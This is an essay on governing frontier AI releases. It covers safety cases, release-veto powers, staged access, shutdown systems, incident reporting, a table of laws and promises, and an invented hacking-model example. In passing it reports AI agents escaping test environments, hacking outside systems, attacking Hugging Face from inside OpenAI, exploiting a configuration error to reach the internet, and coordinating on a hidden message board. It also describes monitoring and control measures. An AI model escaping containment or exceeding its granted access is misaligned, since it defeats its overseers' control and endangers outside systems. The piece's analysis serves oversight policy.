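A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A developer might claim that criminals would gain little from its hosted model because the filters stop most attacks, the company catches most of the rest within hours, and nobody can easily steal the weights. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest. A list of test scores doesn't allow this, because the developer never has to explain why good scores would mean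 the model is safe.

OpenAI wrote in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

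A responsible release policy must also give someone the power to reject the argument. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can overrule it, with a board committee overseeing them. This leaves the decision to the people under the most pressure to launch. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 29 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

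A better arrangement would give one named person the power to refuse a release. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the launch. Only independent directors should be able to overrule a refusal, and they should have to give their reasons in writing. A board could still appoint someone unlikely to refuse, but if a release later caused harm, investigators would know who had approved it and what that person had read.

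### Staged access, monitoring and a way to stop

After a hosted model passes review, the developer can still release it to a limited group first. Security teams might be the first to get it, though whether early access helps them depends on how fast they can make repairs. The developer can look for misuse that the tests missed at each stage of the release.

A developer also needs to be able to stop its model quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, the output of OpenAI's most capable research models stops automatically. Automatic stopping is especially useful for agents that act faster than the staff supervising them.

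Incident reports let other companies and governments learn from one developer's problems. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. European law is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the act's definition of an incident was designed for finished AI systems, so the scope of the reporting duty depends on whether courts read the act by its purpose or by its wording alone. A useful rule would also cover near misses, such as the early sighting of the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

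After an open release, developers can monitor a model only indirectly. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest watching for altered copies on public sites and for misuse of similar hosted models. They consider the sites that distribute models one of the few places left to check users' identities. But people who upload altered versions often drop the original restrictions.

### Models that never leave the company

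A policy that began at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI. The company has since divided a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out these procedures. During research, models have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. Before employees use a model elsewhere in the company, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors would notice unsafe actions.

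The procedures have had some effect. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its standards. It doesn't claim that its closed environments can't be escaped.

Amodei wants the law to reach inside the company too. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes his five principles:

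- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when its training or internal use begins, because it could go wrong or be stolen long before release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would restrain recursive self-improvement.
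- A qualified agency would hold back models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about technology, thinks the power to stop training comes close to "a license to train" and got too little attention.

Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. That may be too short, since the attack on Hugging Face came more than a month after OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board, and a wait of any length helps only if people use it to study the model.

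Rules for internal use are more intrusive than rules for release, since they affect unfinished research and trade secrets. Amodei would address this by telling the public about serious incidents and sharing the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. For the most capable models, the intrusion seems justified, because the public bears some of the risk of an internal accident without any say in it.

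### What is law and what is only promised

The binding requirements in late 2026 mostly concerned disclosure. The strongest proposals, including a power to block training, had not become law.

| Measure | Status | What developers must do or have promised | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | No agency approves releases |
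| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No agency approves releases |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No agency approves releases |
| EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose AI | Binding act, voluntary code | Test the riskiest models, report serious incidents and secure the weights | Yes, but mainly after release |
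| White House accord | Promise by six companies | Set up internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| OpenAI's November procedures | One company's promise | Review safety before each of three stages | No |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Voluntary guidance | Test altered versions and sort models into zones | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal, partly adopted by Anthropic | Assess, test and admit evaluators, and slow down when safeguards lag | Yes, and a training run too |

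Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the state's law as the first in the country to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Regulation has already changed what companies publish. OpenAI, for instance, wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the European code.

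Companies that follow the European code use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Article 93 of the act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. A recall couldn't reach weights that people had already downloaded, however. The code also covers people who change an open model. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that someone who alters a model's capabilities or risks enough becomes its legal provider, with the provider's duties.

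The White House accord is much weaker. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent directors oversee everyone involved. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

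The table leaves out the power to restrict model releases, which the US government already uses. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials approved access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. Without published criteria, companies can't prepare for review, and the public can't tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing critics.

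People who fear giving the government power to block releases should therefore compare a written rule with this practice. Amodei's June proposal would limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with protections against political favoritism. A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to prove, though they wouldn't prevent all of it.

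### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks, though a person has to step in every few hours. The model falls just short of OpenAI's definition of Critical, but its early scores are high enough to trigger a full review. The figures that follow are invented.

The company first plans to host the model. Outside evaluators find that the filters stop 97% of direct requests for an attack, but only 80% when the evaluators split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. The company adds a monitor that tracks all of an account's activity over several days, which raises the 80% to 98%. Its safety case is now sound for ordinary use but weaker for long unattended runs, where an attacker who gets through could do much more damage. The person with the power to refuse approves the model for public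 use without long unattended runs, which only verified security professionals can use.

Two months later, the monitor detects a criminal group using stolen professional accounts. The company bans the accounts, suspends long runs for a day while it rechecks everyone's identity, and reports the incident within 72 hours. The group keeps whatever it has stolen, but nobody else can use the same gap.

Then the company considers publishing the weights. Evaluators remove the model's refusals, retrain it on examples of attacks and connect it to better tools. The altered version no longer needs a person to step in, so it meets the definition of Critical. It completes a simulated attack on a company network in 80 of 100 attempts, compared with 30 for the best open model already available, altered in the same way.

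Most of the first safety case no longer applies, because it relied on filters, monitoring and bans. To release the weights, the company would have to argue that attackers gain little from them, and the comparison of 80 with 30 contradicts that. The company therefore keeps the model hosted, gives approved researchers supervised access to the weights, and agrees to review the decision every three months.

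Six months later, a foreign developer publishes a model that completes 75 of the 100 attacks after the same changes. Publishing the first company's weights would now give attackers little they don't already have, and defenders might benefit from a second model they can run privately. The reviewer could reasonably approve the release. A regulator worried about accumulating risk would also ask whether defenses had improved since the baseline was 30 attacks, and might still reject it.

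### Objections and replies

Rules like these might entrench the companies that can already afford them, as Anthropic's critics argue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI needs during development. At a similar rate, a new company spending $500 million on computing would pay another $100 million.

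A capability threshold exempts most small developers, since few of them build models near the frontier, but it still covers a start-up trying to catch the leaders. Governments could lower that start-up's costs by running the tests themselves and sharing the methods, but they couldn't remove the cost of monitoring. If the start-up's model is as dangerous as the leaders', the company's small size is a poor reason to exempt it.

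Another problem is that companies can drop their promises. Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI is backing away from Altman's pledge and toward the accord's weaker terms. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company sometimes keeps an expensive promise, but OpenAI also decides when the pause ends. California's law partly solves this, since the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, so the law should also set minimum requirements for it.

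Courts can help as well, though lawsuits usually come after the harm. California has sued OpenAI and wants a judge to order better safeguards. The suit concerns agents escaping test environments, which EconoTimes reports happened at least 80 times. Amodei agrees that following safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

National rules also can't stop a release abroad, but Chinese developers can be influenced to some extent. Z.AI helped write the open-weight framework, and China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has called for open-model developers to agree on rules and prohibited uses. Amodei welcomes a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. None of this binds other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot. A sensible national rule would therefore take foreign releases into account, as the invented company did when it reviewed its decision.

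The objection that testing may miss what matters is harder to answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests would find it 80% of the time, with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%, since 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022. That is a large improvement, but if ten such models pass, the chance that at least one is dangerous is still about 20%.

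Developers of hosted models can deal with some of what the tests miss by monitoring the models and halting them quickly. Embedded evaluators may also notice behavior in daily use that a model wouldn't show in a test. After an open release, developers can't rely on these measures to correct for what the tests missed. No test can give much assurance about a danger that nobody has thought of, and a cautious threshold is only a crude way to allow for such dangers.

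### What supporters of open release could accept

Supporters of open release could accept much of this without giving up their main aims. A duty to test doesn't limit who may have a model. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI all tested models before publishing the weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support incident reports. Concordia AI and Z.AI would ask for only light checks on models well below the frontier, which include nearly everything that hobbyists, universities and small companies release.

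Limits on access are harder to accept, and their terms would matter a great deal. A hold on a model's weights could expire after six months unless the regulator showed in public why it should continue. The publication of a comparable model could also trigger a new review. During the hold, security teams and independent researchers would have a right to use the model, so their access wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. In return, supporters of release would have to accept that some models will fail the review and stay closed for years.

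They would probably accept this more readily for biology than for hacking, where defenders gain much more from having the same model as the attackers. A government could reasonably start with strict limits on open models that exceed a biological risk threshold, and use shorter, renewable holds for models that are dangerous mainly because they can hack.
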